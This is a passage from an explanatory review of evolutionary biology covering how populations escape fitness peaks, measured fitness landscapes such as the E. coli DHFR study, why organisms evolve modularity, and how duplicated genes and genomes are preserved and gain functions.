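In *Rapid Evolutionary Escape by Large Populations from Local Fitness Peaks Is Likely in Nature*, Weinreich and Chao (2005) calculated the population size above which the second mechanism is faster, and concluded that both mechanisms probably operate in nature. The time to escape by the second mechanism falls sharply as the population grows. Recombination can separate the two mutations before they spread, but this is unlikely if they are in the same gene.

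The speed of this process depends heavily on the mutation rate. Suppose a population of 100 million is on a peak, and each single mutant is 10 percent less fit. With a mutation rate *u* and a disadvantage *s*, a population of size *N* contains on average *Nu*/*s* carriers of each mutation. If *u* is 10⁻⁵, as in some viruses, there are 10,000 carriers of each, and a double mutant arises about once every five generations. If *u* is 10⁻¹⁰, which is closer to the rate in bacteria, that particular pair arises about once every 50 billion generations. The population could still escape sooner if many different pairs lead to higher peaks.

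### Measured landscapes

In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in the gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects *E. coli* from antibiotics. Five mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, but fitness rose at every step in only 18 of them (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). Sign epistasis blocked the other 85 percent of the direct paths to the five-mutation variant, but a population can reach it by any one of the 18 open paths.

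An experiment on five mutations, each present or absent, covers only 32 genotypes. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene *folA* and measured the fitness of 99.7 percent of the 262,144 possible variants. The nine letters encode three amino acids of dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks, and mutations in them can make the bacteria resistant. The researchers grew the variants together in six parallel cultures, at a dose of trimethoprim that halved growth. They sequenced each culture before and after, and calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its share of the population.

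Only 7 percent of the variants had a working enzyme. That is above the percolation threshold of 3.7 percent for 27 neighbours, but again the working variants were far from randomly scattered. The number of links between them implies that a working variant had on average 18 working neighbours out of 27, compared with about two under random scatter.

Papkou and colleagues analysed the working variants together with their non-working neighbours, 135,178 in all. They found 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the normal gene and only 74 were high. They then simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting points, and 76.5 percent ended on one of the high peaks. In more detailed simulations of whole populations, with competition between lineages, the figure was 73.1 percent. Escapes from peaks were rare in those simulations, so valley crossing does not explain the result.

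A typical high peak had uphill paths from 69 percent of all variants, while a typical low peak had them from just 28 variants. Individual paths were often blocked. Of the shortest paths to a high peak, 86 percent were open from two mutations away, 21 percent from five, and 1 percent from nine. But the number of paths grows so quickly with distance that the average variant still had about 1,200 open shortest paths to high peaks, and only two to low ones.

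Epistasis can also slow evolution by forcing a population to take a longer path. Srivastava and colleagues say researchers have studied this less than the risk of getting stuck. The detours were small in the DHFR landscape, where the shortest uphill path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct path had been open. Papkou and colleagues concluded that bypasses through extra dimensions did little to make the high peaks accessible in this landscape, unlike in the folding models.

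The high peaks were also about as far apart as randomly chosen variants, whereas Østman and Adami found that peaks clustered in the NK model. Yet the high peaks shared about 90 percent of the starting points from which walks could reach them. All 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position, and most successful walks acquired one of these first. After that, the high peak a population reached depended on chance. This can matter later because only some of these variants also resist a modified form of the drug.

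### How typical is the DHFR landscape?

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the analysis on the full DHFR data and five other landscapes. They scored each variant by its fitness or by a stand-in such as binding strength. They also shuffled the values at random among the variants to see how many peaks a fully random landscape would have:

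| Landscape | Sites that varied | Variants measured | Peaks | Peaks relative to shuffled landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, *E. coli* | 9 DNA letters | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| Ribosome attachment site, *E. coli* | 9 letters | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Transfer RNA, yeast | 10 letters | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Spike protein, coronavirus | 15 sites | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |
| Fluorescent protein, sea anemone | 13 amino acids | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
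| Antibody-binding protein, *Streptococcus* | 4 amino acids | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |

The share of walks that reached the top 14 percent of peaks ranged from 32.4 percent, for the fluorescent protein, to 96.9 percent. On fully random landscapes, the share was about 25 percent, whether 5 or 10 sites varied. In every measured landscape, walks reached higher peaks from more starting points than lower ones, but this did not guarantee that most walks would reach the higher peaks.

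Li and Zhang also corrected Papkou and colleagues' claim that their 514 peaks were about as many as a fully random landscape would have. A random landscape would have 5,913 peaks, or 1,487 if one shuffles only the working variants. The DHFR landscape is therefore much smoother than it seemed, and the success of walks on it is less surprising. Li and Zhang compared each measured landscape with simulated ones that combine a smooth slope with random noise. Walks on the measured landscapes generally did about as well as, or worse than, walks on simulated landscapes of similar ruggedness. Measurement errors may create false peaks, though, so the real landscapes could be somewhat easier to climb.

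Other recent work also finds landscapes that are rugged but passable. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) report one in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, a protein that switches genes off. *How far can you go?* (2026) describes another DHFR study, by D'Costa and colleagues, in which epistasis was extensive but most starting sequences had an uphill path to the highest peak. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* (2026) compares five protein landscapes. The three landscapes that varied only three sites, including the one for DHFR, had relatively few local optima and an accessible highest peak, so results from small landscapes may be too favourable.

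### A few sites in one gene

All of these experiments cover a tiny part of a genome. Papkou and colleagues varied nine letters out of the 4.6 million in *E. coli*, and varying just 30 would produce more than 10¹⁸ genotypes. They also chose positions where resistance mutations were known to occur. Sites that depend on each other more closely, such as those that carry out an enzyme's chemical reaction, might have fewer open paths.

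Small landscapes could make evolution look either more or less likely to get stuck than it really is. A genotype that is a peak when nine letters vary may have a fitter neighbour that differs at a tenth, as the yeast peaks did when researchers included more genes. But the experiments provide little evidence about conflicts between distant genes, which would have to multiply with genome size for Kauffman's catastrophe to occur. Researchers also can't settle the question by counting interacting pairs. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof that a landscape with very many genes can have a single peak even if almost every pair of genes shows reciprocal sign epistasis.

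Li and Zhang suggest that with very many sites, crossing fitness valleys may be less of a problem than finding a fitter genotype among a vast number of equally fit ones. If so, a population with a large genome would seldom be permanently stuck, but it could drift for a long time between improvements.

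## Why are organisms built in modules?

In Kauffman's NK model, adding genes does not lower the fitness peaks as long as each gene interacts with only a few others. Organisms could keep interactions few by arranging their genes and traits in modules, which are groups with many interactions within them and few between them. Wagner and Altenberg describe a modular organism as one in which a mutation mainly affects traits that serve the same function, so a mutation that improves the eyes has little effect on the wings.

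Modularity may make organisms easier to improve by limiting how many functions each mutation affects. Suppose a mutation improves one function and has an even chance of harming each other function it affects. The chance that it harms none of the others is 1 in 512 if it affects nine of them, but 1 in 2 if it affects only one. In Fisher's geometric model, however, modularity only partly removed the cost of complexity.

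### An advantage that comes too late

This benefit doesn't explain how modules arose. Selection acts on present fitness, so a mutation that makes a genome more modular without changing any trait gives its carrier no immediate advantage. The carrier's descendants may adapt faster, but in a sexual species recombination soon separates the mutation from the improvements it made possible.

Wagner and Altenberg distinguish two ways modules can form. Separate parts can become linked, or a linked whole can split up, which they call parcellation. They think parcellation was more common in animals. Insects, for example, descend from animals with a row of similar segments, which later specialised.

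They suggest that selection could cause parcellation when one trait has to change while the others have to stay the same. If mutations that enlarge the wings also deform the legs, selection favours any variant of another gene that suppresses the effect on the legs. But this works slowly. In a simulation with 100 genes and a population of 200, the capacity of the selected trait to vary rose gradually over about 4,000 generations. The trait itself moved 14 standard deviations in that time. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, add that population-genetic models of this mechanism have failed to produce more modularity, perhaps because they simplify development too much. (This is Andreas Wagner, who studied neutral networks.)

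Other explanations don't rely on a long-term benefit. A changing environment may keep favoring modular networks, or modularity may be a side effect of selection for something else.

### Goals that keep changing

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits and neural networks under goals that changed but kept the same sub-problems. For example, a circuit with four inputs might have to detect whether the first two inputs differ and the last two also differ. After the goal changes, it has to detect whether either pair differs. Both goals require the circuit to compare the inputs within each pair, but to combine the results differently.

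The networks usually became tangled when the goal stayed constant, with many parts serving several functions. When the goal kept switching, they evolved a module for each sub-problem. They could then adapt to each switch by changing only the connections between modules.

A smaller example shows how a change of environment can remove unnecessary connections. Suppose the activity of a gene is

activity = *a* × food + *b* × temperature

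where food and temperature are +1 when high and −1 when low. The best activity equals the food signal. If food and temperature are always high together, any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 are perfect, so selection doesn't remove the useless connection to temperature. Now suppose the temperature drops while food stays high. The gene is perfect only if *a* − *b* = 1, and the only values that work in both environments are *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A population that adapts to the cold by the smallest sufficient change will arrive at exactly these values.

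Switching goals can also speed up evolution. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) notes that simulated circuits and RNA molecules reached their goals much faster when the goals varied in this way than when they stayed constant. The paper's own model is simple enough to solve exactly, and it suggests a mechanism for both the faster evolution and the modules.

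The weakness of this explanation is that it requires goals to keep changing. In the simulations, networks that were already modular quickly lost their modules under a constant goal, because non-modular networks performed better. Real environments change, but nobody knows how often they combine old sub-problems in new ways. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner give the example of the genes that pattern each segment of a fly's body. These genes form a robust module, yet the demands on a fly's segments seem unlikely to keep changing.

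### A cost for every connection

Connections may also be a disadvantage in themselves. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether selection against these disadvantages would produce modules even in an unchanging environment.

Clune and colleagues evolved networks that received an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns counted as objects, and the network had to answer whether both halves contained one. In 50 trials, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, because they assumed that performance matters more. Each trial followed 1,000 networks for 25,000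 generations.

They measured modularity with a score called *Q*. An algorithm divides the network into the most distinct groups it can find, and *Q* is the share of connections inside those groups minus the share expected by chance. If a network splits into two equal halves, half of its connections would be expected to fall inside them by chance. A *Q* of 0.42 then means that 92 percent of connections lie inside the halves, and 0.18 means 68 percent.

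After the main trials, Clune and colleagues took networks that had reached perfect accuracy and gave them a new task, to answer whether either half contained an object. They also ran this experiment in the opposite direction. The table gives medians, except for the third row:

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
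| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

A wider search found perfect networks with many different levels of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone does not lead to modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Adding selection for low connection costs moved populations towards these networks and away from regions where populations selected only for accuracy often got stuck.

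Modules did not evolve when mutations simply deleted connections ten times as often as they added them, so selection against the connection cost was essential. The connection cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that required information from all eight pixels at once. In an unchanging environment, it produced about as much modularity as switching goals at the most effective rate, and combining the two produced more.

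The evidence that modularity itself sped up adaptation is less clear. Networks that evolved under a connection cost also had fewer nodes and connections to adjust, and the cost still applied while they adapted to the new task. The new task also reused the old sub-problems, which is the kind of change that should favour modular networks most. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports that connection costs also produced modules nested within larger modules, and that this nesting improved adaptability even after accounting for modularity.

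Connection costs are well established in nervous systems, where the wiring seems to be close to the shortest possible. They are less certain in gene networks. Clune and colleagues suggest that the DNA near a gene has room for only so many regulatory proteins, and that extra steps in a signalling pathway delay the response, but they did not test either idea.

Gene networks might also lose connections even if keeping them carries no penalty. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply the strength of an interaction by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. Halving or doubling a strength of 0.01 leaves it close to zero, so weak interactions tend to stay weak under multiplication, while adding a random number can make them strong in one step. In the model, multiplicative mutations produced modules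 when the goals were modular, and additive mutations did not. According to the abstract, real mutations are more like multiplication.

### Several patterns from one genome

In every animal and plant with specialised parts, the same genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body, while some genes must behave the same way in all of them. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner studied this requirement. Interactions between genes whose activity has to change and genes whose activity has to stay the same make it harder to meet, so selection should remove them.

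The simulated networks had ten genes that switched each other on and off. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one particular pattern of activity. For the next 1,500 generations, it favoured networks that could produce that pattern from some starting conditions and a second pattern from others. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns, and the other five had opposite activity in the two.

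Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the modularity measure *Q* rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and the genes separated into the five that changed between patterns and the five that did not. Modularity did not rise when selection favoured only the first pattern, or when all ten genes had to change between patterns. A third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups raised modularity further.

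The modules also made some new patterns easier to evolve. After selection for three patterns, populations adapted much faster to a fourth that combined the states of existing modules than to a random one. This could help explain co-option, in which old parts take on a new function. For example, the gene network that patterns the insect wing also positions the eyespots in butterflies.

Unlike switching goals, this mechanism works in a constant environment, because a body needs all its cell types at once. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner cite arthropods as supporting evidence. In species whose segments differ strongly along the body, the processes that form segments and those that shape limbs interact less with each other than in species whose segments are alike. A proper test would need to compare the gene networks of several related species, but Espinosa-Soto and Wagner did not have that data.

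The result also depends on how the model represents genes. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites had target patterns that alternated over time. Modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change. That model used continuous gene activity and presented the targets in turn, whereas Espinosa-Soto and Wagner used on-off genes and required both patterns together. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's mutation rule also kept networks sparse, with two or three regulators per gene. According to *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, selection for a second pattern raises modularity more in sparser networks. Keeping connections few, for example through a connection cost, may therefore make this mechanism more effective.

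### Bacteria in changeable habitats

If changing goals produce modules, bacteria in variable habitats should have more modular metabolisms. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, tested this in 117 species. They ranked habitats from the inside of a host, the most constant, to soil, the most variable. For each species, they built a network that links two chemical compounds if a reaction turns one into the other.

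Bacteria from more variable habitats had more modular metabolic networks, with a correlation of 0.63 between variability and modularity. Their networks were also larger, and a statistical correction for size lowered the correlation to 0.24. When Parter and colleagues instead reduced every network to 60 compounds, the correlation was 0.59.

Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species and found that the result depended on the version of the reaction database. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version and −0.03 with the updated one. The update had enlarged the typical network by about half, but it affected some species differently from others. In bacteria that depend on a host, it mostly added new pathways, which could form modules of their own. In the others, it added more links between compounds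 already in the network, which tended to make the modules less distinct. Takemoto concluded that the original correlation probably came from missing reactions, though he did not rule out that habitat has an effect when variability is better defined.

Even a real correlation would not show that variable habitats cause modularity. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that bacteria with modular metabolisms may adapt more easily and so spread to more habitats.

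Parter and colleagues also compared two related bacteria. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making the amino acid histidine and the purines it needs for DNA. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, always makes histidine for its host. Its histidine pathway releases a compound that it also uses to make purines, and *Buchnera* has lost the separate route to that compound. This merging of pathways is what the simulations predict when a goal stops changing. But *Buchnera* has lost most of its ancestors' genes, and random drift may have removed many of them, so the merged pathways are weak evidence that selection favoured a less modular design.

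### Limbs and skulls

Arms and legs develop with many of the same genes, so we might expect a change in one to change the other. In 2010 Nathan Young, Günter Wagner and Benedikt Hallgrímsson compared limb bones and found that arm and leg lengths varied together less closely in apes and humans than in monkeys that walk on four legs. They inferred that a common ancestor of apes and humans had already lost some of the genetic links between the limbs, and that this later made it easier for humans to evolve long legs and short arms.

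Skulls provide similar but less direct evidence. In 2009 Gabriel Marroig and colleagues used the correlations between skull measurements in many groups of mammals to calculate how each group's skulls would respond to selection in different directions. Skulls with strongly correlated traits would tend to change mainly in overall size, even when selection favoured a different change. Skulls with more weakly correlated traits would respond more closely to what selection favoured.

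Both studies suggest that modularity makes it easier for a lineage to change one part at a time. But their evidence for genetic links is indirect, since it comes from how traits vary together, and the species they compare differ in many other ways. The studies also don't show why the links weakened. In apes, selection for different uses of the arms and legs may have begun before the links weakened.

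### Separate functions, shared wiring

A gene network can also have separable functions without separate groups of genes. In *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019) studied four genes that help divide the fruit fly embryo into segments. These gap genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, regulate one another so densely that the network can't be sensibly divided into modules.

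Verd and colleagues used a mathematical model they had fitted to measurements of gene activity in embryos. At each position along the embryo, they removed one gene at a time from the model and checked whether the remaining three still behaved correctly. Between 35 and 47 percent of the way from head to tail, removing *knirps* made almost no difference. The same was true of *giant* between 49 and 59 percent, and of *hunchback* between 61 and 75 percent.

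The network therefore works as three overlapping circuits of three genes each. The circuits have the same pattern of connections but differ in the strength of those connections. As the embryo develops, the boundaries between regions of gene activity stay in place nearer the head but shift towards the head in the tail region.

Each gap gene belongs to more than one circuit, but a mutation can affect some of those circuits more than others. The middle circuit is close to a tipping point between the two kinds of behaviour, so a small change in the strength of an interaction can move the border between them. Circuits far from a tipping point hardly respond to the same change. Verd and colleagues argue that this difference in sensitivity explains why some features of the system have evolved more readily than others among flies, midges and mosquitoes.

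Scores such as *Q* detect only modules in the wiring, so they would miss these circuits. An organism's functions may therefore still be able to evolve separately even if its gene network has a low score.

### Too little pleiotropy

Hansen (2003), in *Is modularity necessary for evolvability?*, disputed the idea that the most modular organism is the most evolvable. Limiting each gene to one function prevents side effects but leaves fewer genes that can change each trait. Pavlicev, Cheverud and Hansen, in *The relationship between pleiotropy and evolvability*, likewise note that restricting pleiotropy reduces the genetic variation in traits.

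Suppose selection favours longer wings while the legs have to stay the same length. If *V* is the genetic variance in wing length and *r* is the genetic correlation between wings and legs, the variance that selection can use is

usable variance = *V* × (1 − *r*²)

In a fully modular organism with 20 genes, ten affect only the wings and ten only the legs. If each gene adds one unit of variance to each trait it affects, *V* is 10, *r* is zero, and selection can use all ten units. If all 20 genes affect both traits, *V* is 20. When their effects on wings and legs are unrelated, *r* is still about zero, so selection can use about 20 units. Selection can combine a variant that lengthens both wings and legs with one that lengthens wings and shortens legs, and the effects on the legs cancel out. Sharing genes leaves more usable variance than modularity until *r* reaches about 0.7. If *r* is 0.9,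 only 3.8 units are usable.

This advantage depends on how large the effects of pleiotropic genes are, just as Orr's cost of complexity does. If a gene's total effect were fixed, sharing it between two traits would halve the variance it adds to each. The shared design would then have ten usable units at best, no more than the modular one. The measurements in mice and yeast suggest that total effects are not fixed, which favours Hansen's argument. The shared design also needs a population that already holds many variants, because a population that depends on one new mutation at a time bears each side effect until another mutation compensates for it.

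Altenberg argues that the benefits credited to modularity come from a match between the ways an organism tends to vary and the changes that selection favours. Modules help when selection favours a change in one part alone, but shared genes are better when it favours several parts changing together. An animal's left and right legs, for example, develop from the same genes, so one mutation can lengthen both. If each leg had its own genes, longer legs would take two mutations, and the first would leave the animal lopsided.

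## How do organisms gain new genes without breaking old functions?

A second copy of a gene could remove the conflicts that pleiotropy causes, because one copy could change while the other kept doing the original job. Spare copies are common because errors in copying DNA often duplicate genes, and sometimes whole genomes. But mutations may disable a spare copy before it becomes useful.

### A spare copy usually breaks first

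The geneticist Susumu Ohno argued in *Evolution by Gene Duplication* (1970) that duplicating a gene frees one copy from selection. As long as the other copy works, the spare can accumulate what he called "formerly forbidden mutations", which would have harmed an organism with a single copy. Some combination of these mutations might eventually give the spare a new function.

The weakness of this idea is that far more mutations disable a gene than improve it, and selection does not protect a copy the organism can do without. Suppose disabling mutations hit each copy at a rate of *u* per generation. Unless the population is very large, the chance that it has lost one of the two copies after *t* generations is about

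1 − e^(−2*ut*)

*Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) uses a rate of one in a million as an example. At that rate, half of all pairs of duplicate genes lose a copy within about 350,000 generations, and 86 percent do within a million. Biologists call this problem Ohno's dilemma.

Yet real genomes keep many more duplicates than the formula predicts. The ancestors of maize doubled their genome about 11 million years ago, and 72 percent of the duplicated genes still have two working copies. For an annual plant like maize, the formula predicts that fewer than one pair in a billion would survive that long. The clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* has kept about half of its duplicates for 30 million years. Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most of these copies had gained new functions, so something else was probably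 preserving them.

### A test with fluorescent bacteria

In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025), Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues gave *E. coli* either one or two working copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. The single-copy bacteria also carried a second, disabled copy. The researchers placed the two copies in opposite directions on the DNA, which stopped the bacteria from gaining or losing copies. In each of five rounds, they mutated the genes heavily and kept the cells that glowed brightest in green. They kept the top 60 percent in the first round, but only the top 0.01 percent in the last three.

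The results supported the first part of Ohno's argument. After the first round of mutation, 74 percent of the single-copy cells had stopped glowing, compared with 59 percent of the double-copy cells. This difference is about what chance alone predicts, because if each copy breaks independently with a probability of 0.74, both break with a probability of 0.74², or 0.55. The double-copy populations also became more diverse. In these populations, one pair of helpful mutations exceeded a frequency of 1 percent in the third round, one round earlier than in the single-copy populations, though such combinations were rare in both.

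But the double-copy populations did not improve faster. They glowed more brightly throughout because they started with more of the protein. Relative to their starting brightness, the single-copy populations improved at least as much. After one round, 38 percent of the double-copy cells had a broken copy, and after four rounds, 81 percent did.

The test may understate the value of a spare copy. Single mutations were enough to make the protein much greener, and they appeared in the first round in both kinds of population. Duplication might help more when a function needs several mutations at once. In another version of the experiment, Mihajlovic and colleagues selected for both green and blue light, expecting each copy to specialise in one colour, but they found no specialisation.

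### Copies that divide the work

Force and colleagues proposed that harmful mutations can preserve both copies of a duplicated gene. Many genes have several control regions, stretches of DNA that each switch the gene on in a different part of the body. Suppose a gene is active in the fins and the brain. After duplication, copy A loses its fin region, which does no harm because copy B still works in the fins. Copy B then loses its brain region, also harmlessly, because copy A still works in the brain. The organism now needs both copies, so selection preserves them, although neither has gained a new function.

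The chance of this outcome depends on the number of control regions, *z*. Let *u*_r be the rate at which mutations destroy each region, and *u*_c the rate at which they destroy the part of the gene that encodes the protein. The first lasting mutation has to hit a control region, say in copy A, or that copy is lost. Copy B must now keep that region and its protein. The next mutation can therefore destroy copy A's protein, or remove one of the other *z* − 1 regions from either copy. If it removes one from copy B, both copies become essential. The chance of reaching this point in two steps is

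[*z* *u*_r / (*u*_c + *z* *u*_r)] × [(*z* − 1) *u*_r / (*u*_c + 2(*z* − 1) *u*_r)]

Copy A may also lose several regions before copy B loses its first, and adding the chances of those routes gives the total chance of ending up with two working copies. If mutations destroy each region 30 percent as often as they destroy the protein, that total is 7 percent for a gene with two regions, 30 percent for five and 53 percent for ten. A gene with more complicated control is therefore more likely to leave two working copies.

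Zebrafish may be an example. Mice and chickens have one *engrailed-1* gene, which is active in the developing forelimbs and in certain nerve cells of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Zebrafish have two, one active in the fin buds and the other in the nerve cells. The model predicts this division, although Force and colleagues say a definitive test would have to identify the control regions responsible.

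Dividing the work reduces pleiotropy, though it doesn't add a function. A mutation in the fin copy no longer affects the nerve cells, so selection can change the fins separately. *Subfunctionalization of duplicated genes as a transition state to neofunctionalization* (Rastogi and Liberles, 2005) simulated proteins that bind to other molecules and found that division was often a stage on the way to a new function. *The limits of subfunctionalization* (MacCarthy and Bergman, 2007) simulated gene networks and found that division of control regions peaked and then declined, while genes kept gaining new interactions. This happened even though selection favoured no change in the organism.

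### Many copies of a weak gene

The new function may also come before the duplication. Many enzymes have a weak side activity that makes no difference to the organism until its environment changes. If the side activity becomes useful, extra copies of the gene help at once because they produce more of the enzyme. Selection then keeps the copies while mutations improve the side activity.

Joakim Näsvall and colleagues demonstrated this process in the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* in *Real-Time Evolution of New Genes by Innovation, Amplification, and Divergence* (2012). They started with a gene whose enzyme helped make two amino acids, histidine and tryptophan, but did both jobs poorly. When they grew the bacteria without either amino acid, selection favoured those with more copies of the gene, up to 20. Later mutations made some copies better at one of the two jobs, and others better at both.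 As good copies appeared, selection no longer preserved the less improved ones, so the bacteria could lose them. The process took a few thousand generations, or about a year, according to Uppsala University's *Evolution of new genes in the laboratory in real time* (2012).

Extra copies also provide more targets for mutation. A cell with 20 copies is 20 times as likely as a cell with one to acquire a particular mutation in one of them. Mihajlovic and colleagues deliberately excluded this process by fixing the number of copies at two, so their result doesn't contradict Näsvall's.

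When a gene is amplified, the first duplication usually includes tens or even hundreds of neighbouring genes, as *Amplicon Remodeling and Genomic Mutations Drive Population Dynamics after Segmental Amplification* explains, and the excess proteins from those genes limit how many copies a cell can tolerate. Mutations that improve the amplified gene itself may also be slow to arise. *Mutations that improve efficiency of a weak-link enzyme are rare* reports that helpful mutations were more common elsewhere in the genome.

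Some new functions don't need a second gene. Lundin, Näsvall and Andersson (2020) explain in *Mutational Pathways and Trade-Offs Between HisA and TrpF Functions* that duplication is favoured when improving the new activity badly damages the old one. When the damage is slight, a single enzyme can evolve to do both jobs.

### Doubling the whole genome

Organisms sometimes duplicate every gene at once. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in "snowflake" yeast, whose cells stay attached after dividing and form branching clusters. Every day, the researchers kept the clusters that sank fastest, which favoured large ones. All ten populations started with two sets of chromosomes. By day 50, yeast with four sets dominated every population and still did on day 1,000, after about 5,000 generations.

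This was surprising because yeast with four sets of chromosomes usually lose the extra DNA. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Genomic Convergence toward Diploidy in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, all ten lines that started with four sets had smaller genomes by generation 1,766.

The snowflake yeast kept their extra sets of chromosomes because cells with four sets are bigger and longer, and so form bigger clusters. When Tong and colleagues engineered yeast with four sets and grew them with ordinary ones under the same selection, the engineered yeast's share rose from 53 to 82 percent in three days. When the researchers grew yeast from day 1,000 under conditions that favoured small clusters, 22 of 40 populations lost DNA within 70 days, and nine of these returned to about two sets.

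The doubled genome later gave the yeast a new way to evolve larger size. In the five populations that lived without using oxygen, clusters grew to about 20,000 times their original size, big enough to see with the naked eye. These yeast had also gained or lost copies of individual chromosomes. Of 25 descendants that spontaneously lost their large size, 24 had changed chromosome numbers again. Where these changes affected chromosomes whose numbers had shifted when large size first evolved, they always reversed the earlier shift. This is good evidence that the chromosome changes helped produce the large clusters, though the researchers did not work out how. The other five populations also kept their doubled genomes but stayed microscopic, because a lack of oxygen inside large clusters limited their growth.

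Doubling the genome can also slow later adaptation. Fisher, Buskirk and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive genome duplication affects patterns of molecular evolution in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, followed 46 yeast populations that began with one set of chromosomes and repeatedly evolved two. The second set raised fitness immediately and made some new adaptations possible, but the yeast then adapted more slowly. One likely reason is that the unmutated copy of a gene can reduce the benefit of a mutation in the other copy.

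### Keeping only the genes that help

The evolutionary theorist Lee Altenberg studied which new genes survive and how this affects the rest of the genome. He let a model genome grow one gene at a time and kept only genes that did not lower fitness, a process he called constructional selection. The standard NK model instead fixes all the interactions in advance.

In *Numerical Results*, Altenberg (1998) describes a simulated organism with 31 functions that together determine its fitness. Each new gene randomly changes the values of a random set of these functions, from one to all 31. If the gene lowers fitness, it is discarded and another is generated. Otherwise the gene stays, and the organism climbs to a nearby fitness peak through single mutations before the next gene is added. The process ends when the genome has 31 genes.

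At the start, the genes that stayed affected about 16 functions each on average, but this number fell towards one. This is because a gene with wide effects is much less likely to do harm early in the process, when most functions still work poorly. If every function has already reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gene that gives one function a new random value has a one in five chance of improving it. A gene that does this to ten functions raises fitness only if the ten new values average more than 0.8, which happens about once in 3,600 tries.

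In *Evolved Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, fitness kept rising with each added gene. When Altenberg let every new gene stay, fitness rose little once all the functions had genes affecting them. Altenberg (1994) also reported that the landscapes produced by selecting genes were smoother than random NK landscapes with the same pattern of interactions, and had peaks many standard deviations higher. Fewer interactions therefore explain only part of the benefit, because the process also selects genes whose particular effects happen to fit together.

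In Altenberg's model, the number of interactions per gene falls as the genome grows, because selection rejects most genes with many interactions, whereas Kauffman's complexity catastrophe requires that number to rise. Altenberg's explanation also avoids a problem that made modularity hard to explain, which is that selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits. A gene with few side effects spreads because it helps now, and any later gain in evolvability is a by-product.

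Altenberg (1995) notes in *Genome Growth and the Evolution of the Genotype-Phenotype Map* that this by-product also requires later mutations in a gene to have effects similar to those of adding the gene. This is always true in the NK version, because a gene always affects the same functions. A real gene might arrive with few side effects and acquire more as other genes come to depend on it.

In *Knowledge Representation in the Genome*, Altenberg (1985) looked for traces of constructional selection in real genes. In animals and plants, the coding parts of a gene, called exons, are separated by stretches that the cell cuts out. Cells read the code three letters at a time, so an exon whose length is a multiple of three can be inserted into another gene without changing how the rest is read. Altenberg found more such exons in DNA databases than chance would produce. He recognised that the excess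 could also arise if the stretches between exons tended to enter genes at particular positions in the code, so he shuffled those positions 5,000 times. Real genes still had unusually many neighbouring exons whose combined length was a multiple of three, though he called the evidence circumstantial.

### More parts without a new function

Duplication can also add a part that an organism needs but gains nothing from. Cells move protons across membranes with a pump called the V-ATPase, which contains a rotating ring of proteins. In most organisms with complex cells, the ring contains two kinds of protein. In fungi it contains three, called Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16, and yeast needs all three to build a working ring. Vma3 and Vma11 come from a gene that duplicated hundreds of millions of years ago.

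In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues reconstructed the protein that this gene made before it duplicated. They put it into yeast that lacked both Vma3 and Vma11, and the yeast grew well with a ring of only two kinds of protein. According to National Geographic's *Resurrecting Evolution to Solve an 800-Million-Year-Old Puzzle*, the ancestral protein could also replace either modern protein alone.

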